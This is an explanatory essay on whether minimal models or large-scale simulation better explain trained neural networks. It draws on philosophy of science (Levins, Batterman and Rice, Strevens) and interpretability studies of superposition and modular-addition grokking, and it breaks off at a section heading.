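# Minimal models and large-scale simulation as ways to understand AI systems

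## Two ways of studying a trained network, and what assurance asks of them

Minimal models and large-scale simulation are two ways of studying an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI. A minimal model is a very simple representation of the network that keeps only what produces some behaviour. In large-scale simulation, a researcher runs the network on a vast and realistic sample of situations and records what it does. Philosophers of science and AI researchers disagree about whether minimal models give an understanding that simulation, however extensive, cannot. They also disagree about whether that understanding is needed for assurance, which means giving people justified grounds for the claim that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

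### What a trained network is

A network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers can represent text, an image or a sound. The calculation runs through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function to the next layer. A layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, h is the outgoing one, f is the fixed function, and W and b hold the weights. The weights are the same for every input, and a large language model (a network that continues text) has billions of them. The values x and h change with every input and are called activations. Language models also contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier pieces of text the calculation draws on for each word or piece of a word.

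A training program, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with random values. It then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps over an enormous number of examples. A programmer can write the layout and training procedure of an object-recognising network in under a hundred lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and the code contains no description of what any of them is for.

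### Models, simulations and mechanisms

Engineers usually call the network itself a model. Philosophers of science use the word for a representation of something else, called its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the billiard-ball model of a gas and the Bohr model of the atom as standard examples. In that sense, the network is the target, and a model is a researcher's representation of it.

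Most models contain idealisations, which are assumptions known to be false but made to simplify or clarify the model, such as the frictionless plane of school physics. In *The Diverse Aims of Science*, Potochnik follows Michael Weisberg in distinguishing three purposes for them: to make a calculation feasible until a better one becomes possible, to remove all but the most significant causes, and to let several models, each false in a different way, together help explain one phenomenon.

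A minimal model is a deliberately simple representation that keeps only what its maker thinks produces a behaviour and omits or distorts the rest. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, for example, contain only two population sizes and a few rates, with no ages, seasons or delays, but they are enough to show how the two populations can rise and fall in turn. Models this simple usually predict real populations badly, though some philosophers hold that their simplicity is what makes them explanatory.

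Predictive simulation means running a system, or a detailed stand-in for it and its surroundings, on many realistic cases to forecast what it will do. A pharmacy chain might replay 100,000 past customer questions through a new advice network and count how often the answer leaves out a warning about a dangerous drug combination. The simplest form of the method is random sampling, in which the chain draws the questions at random.

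A mechanism is a set of parts that interact to produce a behaviour. In a cistern, for example, the float, arm and valve stop the water at a certain height. A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a network that carries out one identifiable computation. In a language model, it might be a few attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field in which researchers look for such mechanisms in a network's weights and activations.

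Its explanations can be more or less faithful, depending on how closely they match what the network computes, not only what it outputs. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly, and someone explains this by saying that it adds the units, carries, and then adds the tens. This explanation agrees with every output, but it is unfaithful if the weights hold something closer to a memorised table of answers.

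### The network as its own exact simulation

Climate scientists cannot run the atmosphere twice, and their computer models only approximate it. Neuroscientists have even less access to the system they study. Gao and Ganguli (2015) noted in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that the number of neurons one can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would be more than a century before anyone could record all the million to billion neurons in a mammalian circuit that controls complex behaviour.

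A network's developer has neither problem. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can repeat the calculation on the same input and get the same output, apart from slight rounding differences between machines. A language model usually picks each next word by a random draw, but the developer can record and replay the draws. The network itself is therefore a perfect simulation of its response to any one input, though outsiders often lack access to the file.

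A complete record of a network does not by itself explain how the network works. In 2015, Gao and Ganguli used artificial networks as a thought experiment about what neuroscience would be like if it could measure everything. Researchers can read a network's connections, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the whole training history, and "Virtually any experiment we wish to do on these networks, we can do." Yet Gao and Ganguli found that a meaningful understanding of how the networks worked was still missing. Researchers have since traced many mechanisms inside networks, so that conclusion is dated, but the reasoning still holds that a complete record can exist for years without anyone understanding it.

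An exact copy also leaves most of a worried user's questions unanswered. The weights don't contain the network's deployment distribution, which is the mix of situations it meets in real use. That mix depends on customers, web pages, other programs and, where the network acts over many steps, on how all of these respond to what it has just done. Running the copy on one input doesn't show what it will do on the rest, and nobody will ever run them all, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^94 different prompts only twenty pieces long. After more training, the network's successor will have different weights, so the copy won't match it.

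### Levins's trade-off

Ecologists faced a related choice sixty years ago. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) considered a mathematical model that mirrors a community of interacting species one-to-one, with perhaps a hundred simultaneous partial differential equations. He called this the brute-force approach and gave three reasons against it. There would be too many quantities to measure, some of which would each take a lifetime. The equations could not be solved by algebra or by the computers of the day. Even if they could be solved, the answer would be a complicated combination of parameters that "would have no meaning for us".

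For a trained network the trouble with measurement and the trouble with computing power both vanish, since the weights are known exactly and the machine does run. The trouble with meaning is untouched, which makes networks an unusually clean case of it. (Measurement becomes a problem again as soon as one tries to simulate the network's surroundings too.)

Levins's remedy was to simplify, but he held that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at the same time. Generality is roughly the range of systems a model covers. Realism is how closely its assumptions match the processes under study, and precision is how exactly it specifies them. Biologists of his time differed in which of the three they gave up. Fishery researchers gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered to one organism in the short term, solved the equations numerically and got exact, testable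 predictions for that situation. Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism. They used general equations such as Volterra's and hoped that the false assumptions would cancel out or do little harm. Levins and Robert MacArthur gave up precision, using models that specify only whether one quantity rises or falls as another increases.

Levins did not fully trust any single model of this kind, because a result might come from the simplifications and not from the biology. His safeguard was to study the same problem with several models that made different false assumptions and keep the results on which they agreed: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), a defence of the article, identifies the case for using many idealised models as its core. Levins also acknowledged that general models omit factors with small effects, and factors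 with large effects that appear only in rare cases.

In AI, the two methods differ along this trade-off. Running one real network on realistic cases gives precise figures about that network and those cases. Researchers who build a minimal model accept falsehood or vagueness in the hope of covering many networks or conditions at once.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to the trade-off, arguing that some changes to a model, such as an extra term in an equation, can improve all three qualities. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied this. A poor model can become both more general and more realistic. A model already at the limit of what is possible can gain in one respect only by losing in the other, unless a single model is best in both, and Levins put the burden of proof on whoever claims that such a model exists. He added that detail can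 even reduce realism. "Plants need nutrients" is realistic, but a model that names only zinc and magnesium is less so, because omitting nitrogen becomes a serious error once specific nutrients are named.

That reply seems right, but it narrows the claim to models that are already near the limit of what is achievable, and nobody has shown where that limit lies for models of neural networks. A simple model of a network may be poor for reasons other than the trade-off, and more work might make it both more general and more realistic.

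### Prediction, explanation and understanding

The complaint that a result has no meaning for us becomes more precise if we distinguish prediction, explanation and understanding. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and it can be right without anyone knowing why. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly. They denied that it would count as a scientific theory, since nobody could grasp how the predictions come about. An explanation is an account of why something happens, and it can be written in a book that nobody has read. Understanding is something a person has. On de Regt's view, as Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* summarises it, someone who understands a thing can explain it from a theory and has the skill to work with that theory.

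Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, concludes that predictive accuracy trades off against understanding, based on methods for translating activity in the motor cortex into movement. For nearly three decades, researchers used a simple rule. It assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction, that its firing falls off along a cosine curve as the intended movement turns away from that direction, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now believe the cosine and the even spread are both false, but the rule was easy to follow and surprisingly useful. Later methods predict better but are harder to follow. Some neuroscientists don't separate prediction from understanding. Garrett Stanley, for example, proposed in 2013 that successful decoding is itself the test of whether anyone understands the neural code.

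A working test of understanding can combine two ideas. The first comes from James Woodward's work on causal explanation, which de Jong and De Haro (2025) draw on in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*. To use an explanation properly, a person must be able to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. The second is de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Gao and Ganguli take nearly the same standard from Richard Feynman. Physicists understand something about fluids because they can say a lot about a flow without solving its full equations. Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood a brain if a complete simulation were the only way to predict what it does.

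Under the combined test, someone who understands a network's behaviour can say what would happen if conditions were different, and why. Both parts are necessary. Anyone can answer a single what-if question about a network by changing the input and running it, so an oracle would pass Woodward's part of the test, one question at a time, but would fail to explain why. A persuasive story about the network's inner workings supplies a reason but may still give wrong answers about changed conditions.

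Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes to measure it in both by asking what, why and what-if questions; the wider the range of correct what-if answers, the greater the understanding. What counts as understanding also depends on the person's job. De Jong and De Haro contrast a taxi driver, who must know how a car behaves in bad weather, with a mechanic, who must know what happens when a part changes. For a network, the driver's question might be what happens if customers start to write in Welsh, and the mechanic's might be what happens if the developer removes an attention head. De Jong and De Haro developed their account for physical devices and say that software needs further work, so the parallel is only suggestive. Philosophers have also not settled on a definition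 of understanding. *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping* (Linnemann and Michels, 2026) finds fault with a leading version of the idea that understanding something means grasping what depends on what.

### What assurance may have to claim

How much of this matters in practice depends on what someone wants assurance of. For the pharmacy's advice network there are at least four different claims that its owner, or a regulator, might need to support:

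- How often a known failure occurs. Someone has described the failure, such as the missing warning about a drug combination, and wants its probability p on inputs from the deployment distribution.
- That no unknown failure exists. This covers faults that nobody has described yet, so there is no agreed definition by which to recognise one.
- That a rare catastrophe is rare enough. The expected number of catastrophes is p times the number of uses. If the network answers ten million questions a year and recommends a fatal dose once in a billion answers, that comes to one such answer in a century. At once in a million it is ten a year.
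- That behaviour will hold in new conditions. The value of p belongs to one network and one deployment distribution. New medicines, a new group of customers, access to the ordering system or a retrained successor can each change it.

A spelling corrector may need only the first of these, whereas a network that can order medicines plausibly needs some version of all four. Each claim requires its own evidence. The pharmacy could know precisely how often this year's answers lack a warning and still have no grounds for expecting the same rate once a new class of drugs comes on sale.

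## The philosophical case that leaving detail out explains more

In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), the philosophers of science Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that resemblance can't be the reason scientists learn from some very successful models, because those models look almost nothing like their targets. They think the usual defence of a simple model, that it gets the important things right and distorts only the rest, is wrong for these cases.

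Many systems that differ in detail behave alike at a larger scale, which physicists call universality. Water, air and glycerine have quite different molecules, but the Navier–Stokes equations describe how all of them flow. The equations include density and viscosity but have no terms for molecules, yet engineers rely on these equations for pipes, pumps and aircraft wings. Universality allows a physicist to study a fluid through a crude model that, in Nigel Goldenfeld's phrase, "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Batterman and Rice ask why such a caricature explains anything.

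### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. It has only a few rules:

- Space is a flat grid on which every point has six neighbours.
- All particles have the same mass and speed, and each points in one of the six directions. Two particles at the same point never share a direction.
- At each tick of the clock, every particle hops to the next point in its direction.
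- If the momenta of the particles meeting at a point cancel out, as in a head-on collision, they all turn by 60 degrees. Otherwise they carry on.

Real molecules move in three dimensions at many different speeds, and they attract and repel one another at a distance. The model is therefore wrong about nearly everything on the scale of single particles. But if a physicist divides the grid into patches of many points and averages the number of particles and their momentum over each patch, the averages behave like a fluid. In a channel of half-width a, the flow at a distance y from the centre line has the speed u(y) = u_max(1 − y²/a²). The speed falls from u_max at the centre line to zero at the walls, and a real liquid flowing slowly and steadily through such a channel has the same parabolic profile.

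*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, Travis McKenna's defence of Batterman and Rice, lists locality, conservation and symmetry as the features that the lattice gas and the liquid share. Particles affect only what is near them, collisions leave the number of particles and their total momentum unchanged, and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. The grid has six directions to achieve this symmetry. An earlier lattice gas on a square grid, with four directions, also conserved particles and momentum, but its averaged flow depended on the channel's angle to the grid.

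It is tempting to stop there and say that the lattice gas explains the flow of water because it shares these features with water. Batterman and Rice call this a common features account, and they think it leaves out the part that does the explaining. A list of shared features doesn't answer three questions:

- Why does this kind of flow require locality, conservation and symmetry?
- Why does everything else about the molecules make no difference?
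- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They argue that the lattice gas model explains fluid flow because physicists can show that the details separating it from real fluids are irrelevant to the flow. They accept that the model and real fluids share features, but deny that this makes the model explanatory. On their account, the list of shared features that matter is a by-product of showing that the other details are irrelevant.

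### Renormalisation

The demonstration they have in mind is renormalisation, which discards fine detail in repeated small steps while tracking the effect on large-scale behaviour. The physicist Leo Kadanoff devised a version for magnets that treats a magnet as a grid of atoms, each pointing up or down. His method divides the grid into blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its atoms do. It then works out how strongly the new arrows must influence one another for the magnet as a whole to behave as before, and repeats the procedure on the coarser grid.

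Each round changes the numbers that describe the magnet. Some grow, while others shrink towards zero, and physicists call the details that correspond to the shrinking numbers irrelevant. Eventually the description may reach a fixed point, where another round leaves it unchanged. Different materials that reach the same fixed point belong to the same universality class, and their initial differences have no effect on their large-scale behaviour.

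A simpler case shows the method at work with arithmetic alone. Take a long list of independent random numbers that average zero, add them in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and repeat. The variance, which measures how spread out the numbers are, stays exactly the same. Their skewness, or lopsidedness, shrinks by a factor of √2 in each round. Their excess kurtosis, which compares the tails of the distribution with those of a bell curve, halves. After ten rounds the skewness is 1/32 of its original value and the excess kurtosis is 1/1,024. Coin tosses and dice rolls, once put on the same scale, therefore end up at the same bell curve. (This is the central limit theorem of statistics, approached as a physicist might.)

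The calculation shows that coins and dice lead to the same bell curve, which facts about them stop mattering, and how fast. It also shows which facts still matter. An average slightly different from zero grows by a factor of √2 in every round, and numbers with infinite variance never settle into a bell curve.

Batterman's main example in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) is the behaviour of materials near a critical point. When a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed vessel, the difference between them disappears at a critical temperature T_c. Just below that temperature, their difference in density is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. The exponent β is about 0.33 for fluids with quite different chemistry, and also for certain magnets, where the vanishing quantity is the magnetisation. Renormalisation explains the agreement. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions, the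 symmetry of the system and the range of its forces, but not on its chemistry.

The critical point is also where minimal models have the clearest advantage over simulation. A perfect simulation of carbon dioxide would produce the right exponent for carbon dioxide, but it would give no reason to expect the same exponent in xenon, let alone in a magnet.

### Why there are about as many sons as daughters

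Batterman and Rice's other example comes from biology. Many species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers, although one male could father the offspring of many females. R. A. Fisher explained this in 1930, and Hamilton (1967) set out the argument in numbered steps.

Suppose a population has 25 males and 75 females, who produce 300 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average 300/25 = 12 offspring each and the females 300/75 = 4. A parent who had four sons in that generation can expect 48 grandchildren, and a parent who had four daughters only 16. Genes that make parents more likely to have sons therefore spread, and males become more common. Once there are 50 of each sex, males and females both average six offspring, and having sons is no longer an advantage. If males become the majority, parents of daughters have the advantage for the same reason.

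With M males, F females and N offspring, males average N/M offspring and females N/F, which are equal only when M = F, whatever the value of N. Fisher's own version concerned the resources parents put into raising their young. If a son takes c times the resources of a daughter, the return per unit of resources is equal when N/(cM) = N/F, or F = cM. Where sons take twice the resources, selection favours two daughters for every son.

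The argument leaves out what the animals eat, what kills them and how their bodies determine sex. Batterman and Rice treat it like the lattice gas, arguing that it explains the ratio across so many species because the differences between those species don't affect the ratio. But biologists have no renormalisation calculation to show this, so they have to rely on other models that assume different genetics and still predict equal parental investment in the two sexes.

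That evidence is weaker, since a detail can be missing from the algebra because nobody put it in. Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, the offspring of a few mothers mate with one another before they disperse, so brothers compete with brothers and extra sons are largely wasted. Hamilton calculated that when n mothers share a patch, selection favours a proportion of males of (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half only as n grows large. The mating pattern matters a great deal, but a reader could not tell from Fisher's equations that it was the assumption to check.

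### Strevens and Weisberg on causes

Michael Strevens and Michael Weisberg also hold that leaving things out can improve an explanation, but their reasons concern causes. For Strevens, a good explanation contains only the factors that make a difference to the outcome. The textbook account of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, often assumes that gas molecules never collide with each other. They collide constantly, but in a thin gas the collisions make no difference to the law. On Strevens's view, the false assumption is a way of telling the reader that the collisions don't matter. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, by Rice, describes the test that goes with views of this kind, which is to replace the false assumptions with correct ones and see whether the predictions change much.

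*Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) distinguishes minimalist idealisation, which strips a model down to the core causes, from Galilean idealisation, which simplifies a model temporarily and only to make a calculation feasible. Faster computers remove the reason for a Galilean idealisation but not for a minimalist one, because a modeller who wanted only the core causes has no reason to put the rest back.

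Both views require the model to be accurate about the causes that matter. Rice thinks many good models fail that requirement. In *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, Rice (2019) argues that one usually can't divide a model into an accurate part that explains and an inaccurate part that does no harm. For example, the lattice gas model's false assumptions about space, time and speed enter every step of the calculation, and removing them would leave no calculation. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice proposes instead that scientists can justifiably use an idealised model to explain a system when both belong to the same universality class.

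A follower of Strevens could answer that the lattice gas is accurate at the right level of description, because it conserves momentum as water does. That seems a good answer for this model, and it makes the gap between the two camps smaller than it first looks. The test of replacing a false assumption with a true one is also a way to find out whether a detail is irrelevant. The camps disagree mainly about whether that finding is part of the explanation or only justifies giving it.

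### Objections from Lange and Povich

One objection in Marc Lange's 2015 reply to Batterman and Rice concerns the direction of explanation. If the lattice gas explains the flow of water because both belong to one universality class, then water should equally explain the behaviour of the lattice gas. But scientists never explain a simplified model by appeal to the complex system it represents.

McKenna answers that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. Their target is the pattern across many systems, and neither the lattice gas nor the water explains the other. This meets the objection, but it also means that the model itself does not explain the pattern, as McKenna says outright. On his reading, the renormalisation argument explains it, and the lattice gas is just a convenient member of the class. Batterman and Rice claim more in their abstract, where they call the models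 themselves explanatory.

Lange also argues that their view is really a common features account, because the model and the fluid share the feature of arriving at the same fixed point. McKenna grants that this is a common feature in a "flat-footed sense", but replies that citing it would explain nothing without an account of how the procedure removes irrelevant detail. Lange seems right to call the view a common features account, but the label matters little.

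It matters more whether an explanation has to answer the three questions at all. Lange says it doesn't, because an explanation of fluid flow by a symmetry is complete even if it leaves open why the symmetry holds. This is hard to deny about explanation in general, since every explanation stops somewhere. McKenna's reply is specifically about caricatures. When a model so unlike water reproduces the flow of water, the match could be a mathematical coincidence, and without knowing why it occurs nobody can tell how far to rely on it. Reproducing the parabola in a straight channel gives little reason to trust the lattice gas on the flow around a bridge pier, but renormalisation supplies a better one.

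Mark Povich raises a different objection in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018). He argues that renormalisation can't answer the three questions, at least not by itself. He also defends a broadened common features account, on which a model explains by representing what the behaviour depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal.

There is a real gap in the argument he criticizes. A calculation showing that the shape of the molecules doesn't matter does not show that conservation of momentum does. To show that, someone has to change the conservation rule and find that the flow changes too, much as using a square grid showed that symmetry matters. Once someone has established what the flow depends on, it is natural to say that the lattice gas explains the flow because it gets those things right.

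The dispute continues. Batterman answered Lange and other critics in 2017, and *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (Rice 2022) extended the appeal to universality to active matter, collections of things that propel themselves, such as flocks of birds. The part of the original thesis most in doubt is the claim that a model's resemblance to its target contributes nothing to the explanation. The other part has held up well. Knowing why the details don't matter is different from having a simple model that fits, and that knowledge is what justifies applying the model's conclusions to a system nobody has yet examined.

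### How something could work and how it does work

A simple model can be useful even when nobody has that knowledge, provided its users claim less for it. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines toy models as extremely simple and highly idealised, and distinguishes two kinds. Scientists build embedded toy models within a well-confirmed theory and autonomous ones without such a theory.

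A model of the solar system with one planet and the Sun is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. It leaves out Jupiter, but anyone can use the theory to calculate how much that matters. Even at its closest, Jupiter pulls on the Earth with less than a ten-thousandth of the Sun's force. Reutlinger and his co-authors say that, under certain conditions, a model like this provides how-actually understanding, which is understanding of why the phenomenon in fact occurs.

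Thomas Schelling's model of segregation has no comparable theory to support it. It places two groups of residents on a chessboard and lets residents move if they have too few neighbours of their own group. Even when everyone would be content in a mixed area, the groups tend to separate into blocks. The model shows that mild preferences could produce a segregated city, but not that they did so in Chicago, where lending rules, incomes and law might have been the cause instead. Reutlinger and his co-authors hold that important autonomous models are sometimes best read this way, as sources of how-possibly understanding.

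Fisher's argument shows that one model can provide either kind of explanation, depending on the case. It draws on natural selection and inheritance, which biologists understand well. The argument plausibly gives the actual reason for an equal sex ratio in a species that mates across its whole population, and a possible reason in a species that nobody has observed mating.

### What the argument needs before it applies

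Batterman and Rice, Strevens and Weisberg all make the case for leaving out only details that don't matter, so anyone applying their argument to a system first needs evidence that the omitted details don't matter there. None of them holds that a model explains merely because it is simple, and Emily Sullivan, who studies understanding from machine-learning models, rejects the link between simplicity and understanding altogether.

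The evidence has to concern a particular behaviour at a particular scale. The shape of water molecules strongly affects the temperature at which water boils, but not the profile of its flow in a pipe. Even that profile may not hold in a channel only a few molecules wide, because there is too little fluid to average over.

A derivation like renormalisation is the best evidence that the omitted details do not matter, because it covers a whole class of systems at once and shows where the class ends. Few fields have one, so researchers elsewhere can add a detail back to the model and see whether the result changes, or compare real systems that differ in that detail. These checks cover only the details that somebody thought to test, and they can miss details that matter only in combination. Without any of this evidence, a model may still describe the right mechanism, but it shows only how the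 behaviour could arise.

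## Minimal models of neural networks and what they explain

Neural networks are well suited to minimal models because researchers can often test whether a detail matters by changing it and retraining the network. Some researchers build a tiny network as a stand-in for large ones. Others train a small network on a simple task, work out the algorithm in its weights, and use that algorithm as a minimal model of the network. A third group looks for equations that describe how networks of any size learn.

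### More features than neurons

A single neuron (one unit of a layer) often responds to several unrelated things, so examining neurons one at a time makes it hard to tell what a network computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, investigated one possible cause, that a layer may represent more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text, which the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. These overlap slightly, so one feature's presence looks like a faint trace of others. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition and the false traces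 interference.

To study superposition they built a network that does nothing except compress a list of features and restore it. It turns a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W holds the weights. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network writes each feature into h and reads it out along the same direction. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

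The toy network is drastically idealised. It receives no text or images as input, and in the basic version its features occur independently of one another. This idealisation lets the researchers know exactly which features exist, which nobody knows for a real language model.

With five features of unequal importance and only two numbers in h, what the network learns depends on how often the features occur. When all five are always present, the trained network represents the two most important ones at right angles and doesn't represent the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so overlap between their directions seldom causes interference and adds little to the network's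 error.

### Two features in one dimension

The reason the switch from dropping a feature to overlapping it is abrupt can be seen in the smallest case, which has two features and a single number h. Elhage and colleagues solved several configurations of this case exactly. The calculation below is separate from theirs and assumes that both features are equally important and each is present with probability p.

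One strategy is to store the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The network then reproduces the first feature perfectly. Its best output for the second feature is always the mean, p/2, so the expected loss is that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

The other strategy is to store both features, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. Now h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU turns the unwanted negative number into zero. If both are present, the larger value comes out reduced by the smaller, and the smaller comes out as zero, so each error equals the smaller value. The mean square of that value is 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are present in a fraction p² of cases, so the expected loss is p²/3.

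Overlap gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is about 0.0008 with overlap and 0.016 with a dropped feature. At p = 0.9, the losses are 0.27 and about 0.10. As p falls below 4/7, the lowest achievable loss changes continuously, but the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

Trained networks aren't limited to these two strategies. A replication published with the paper solved the two-feature case exactly and found that the best weights can differ somewhat from 1 and −1. It also found a third solution, for features that are both common and important, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. The network then stores roughly the sum of the two features and can't tell them apart. The two simple strategies therefore perform equally well at 4/7, but the exact threshold for a trained network may be different.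 Elhage and colleagues still saw an abrupt change, both in trained networks and in their theory, when they varied how often the features occurred and how important the second one was.

The same algebra applies to networks that nobody has trained. If the second feature is only I times as important as the first, with I below 1, storing both with overlap gives a lower loss than dropping the second when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature a tenth as important is therefore worth storing only if the features occur less than 16% of the time. Without the ReLU, storing both features with weights 1 and −1 gives a loss of 2p/3, which is worse than dropping one at every value of p. Elhage and colleagues report more generally that a network without such a function never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Calculations like these show which parts of the set-up the behaviour depends on, which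 Povich found missing from renormalisation alone.

Running a finished network on more inputs can't show what would happen with a different design or frequency of features, because its weights reflect only one of each. To find out, Elhage and colleagues trained ten new networks for every point on their diagram, which takes little compute because the networks have so few weights. The algebra explains why the change happens and shows where to expect it.

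### What the toy model leaves open

Superposition also suggests why tiny, deliberate changes to an input can mislead a network. In the two-feature case with overlap, an attacker who raises the second feature from 0 to 0.05 lowers the network's reading of the first by 0.05. Without overlap, that reading would not change. In larger toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, since there are other good explanations.

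Some of Elhage and colleagues' results may be specific to their toy model. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. They wrote that this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly specific to the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same set-up, with every feature equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, in which some features overlap while others are lost, from full representation, in which the network keeps them all.

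This model is closer to what Reutlinger and colleagues call an autonomous toy model than to an embedded one. It shows how overlapping features could produce neurons that respond to unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though they pointed to some matches. In the image-recognition network InceptionV1, for example, more neurons respond to unrelated things in later layers than in earlier ones. Later layers plausibly detect rarer features, and rarity favours overlap in the toy model. Finding out whether large language models store features this way requires evidence from those models.

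Their motive was partly safety. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could list a network's features by listing its neurons, and might then be able to support claims such as "no feature related to deception takes part in this circuit." Such a list would bear on the pharmacy's problem of failures nobody has described yet. Because of superposition, listing the neurons doesn't list the features, so researchers need another way to recover them.

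### Addition on a circle

Elhage and colleagues designed their network and its data to suit the phenomenon they were studying. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, started from a puzzle that others had found in trained networks and then worked out the mechanism.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, starting again from zero when the total reaches the modulus, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and they used 30% of them for training. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues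 had reported delayed jumps of this kind in 2022 and named them grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the algorithm goes like this:

1. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The network stores each as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4.
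2. Combine the two using the school identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives (−0.81, 0.59), the point at 144°, which is 216° + 288° less a full turn.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(A + B − 72°c). The answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score −0.81. The highest score wins.

The algorithm needs no separate rule for starting again from zero, because a full turn of the circle ends where it began.

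With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong ones score 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once. On a circle of frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the usual angle, so a wrong answer that nearly ties with the right one on one circle usually scores much lower on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998. Across all five frequencies, if they counted equally, it would score about 1.4 and the right answer would score 5.

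Correct sums alone would not show that the network works this way. Better evidence comes from ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect:

- Nanda and colleagues approximated 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
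- When they removed everything from the output scores except the parts at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.
- Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly.
- The output weights read the middle layer mainly along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give about 4.73.

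This is good evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the formulas predict how interventions change both what happens inside the network and what it outputs. The tests also suggest that what the explanation omits contributes little to the right answers, and that some of it makes the answers worse.

Networks can also learn other algorithms for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues, however, got broadly consistent results when they varied the number of layers, the prime modulus and the amount of training data.

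### Why the accuracy jumped

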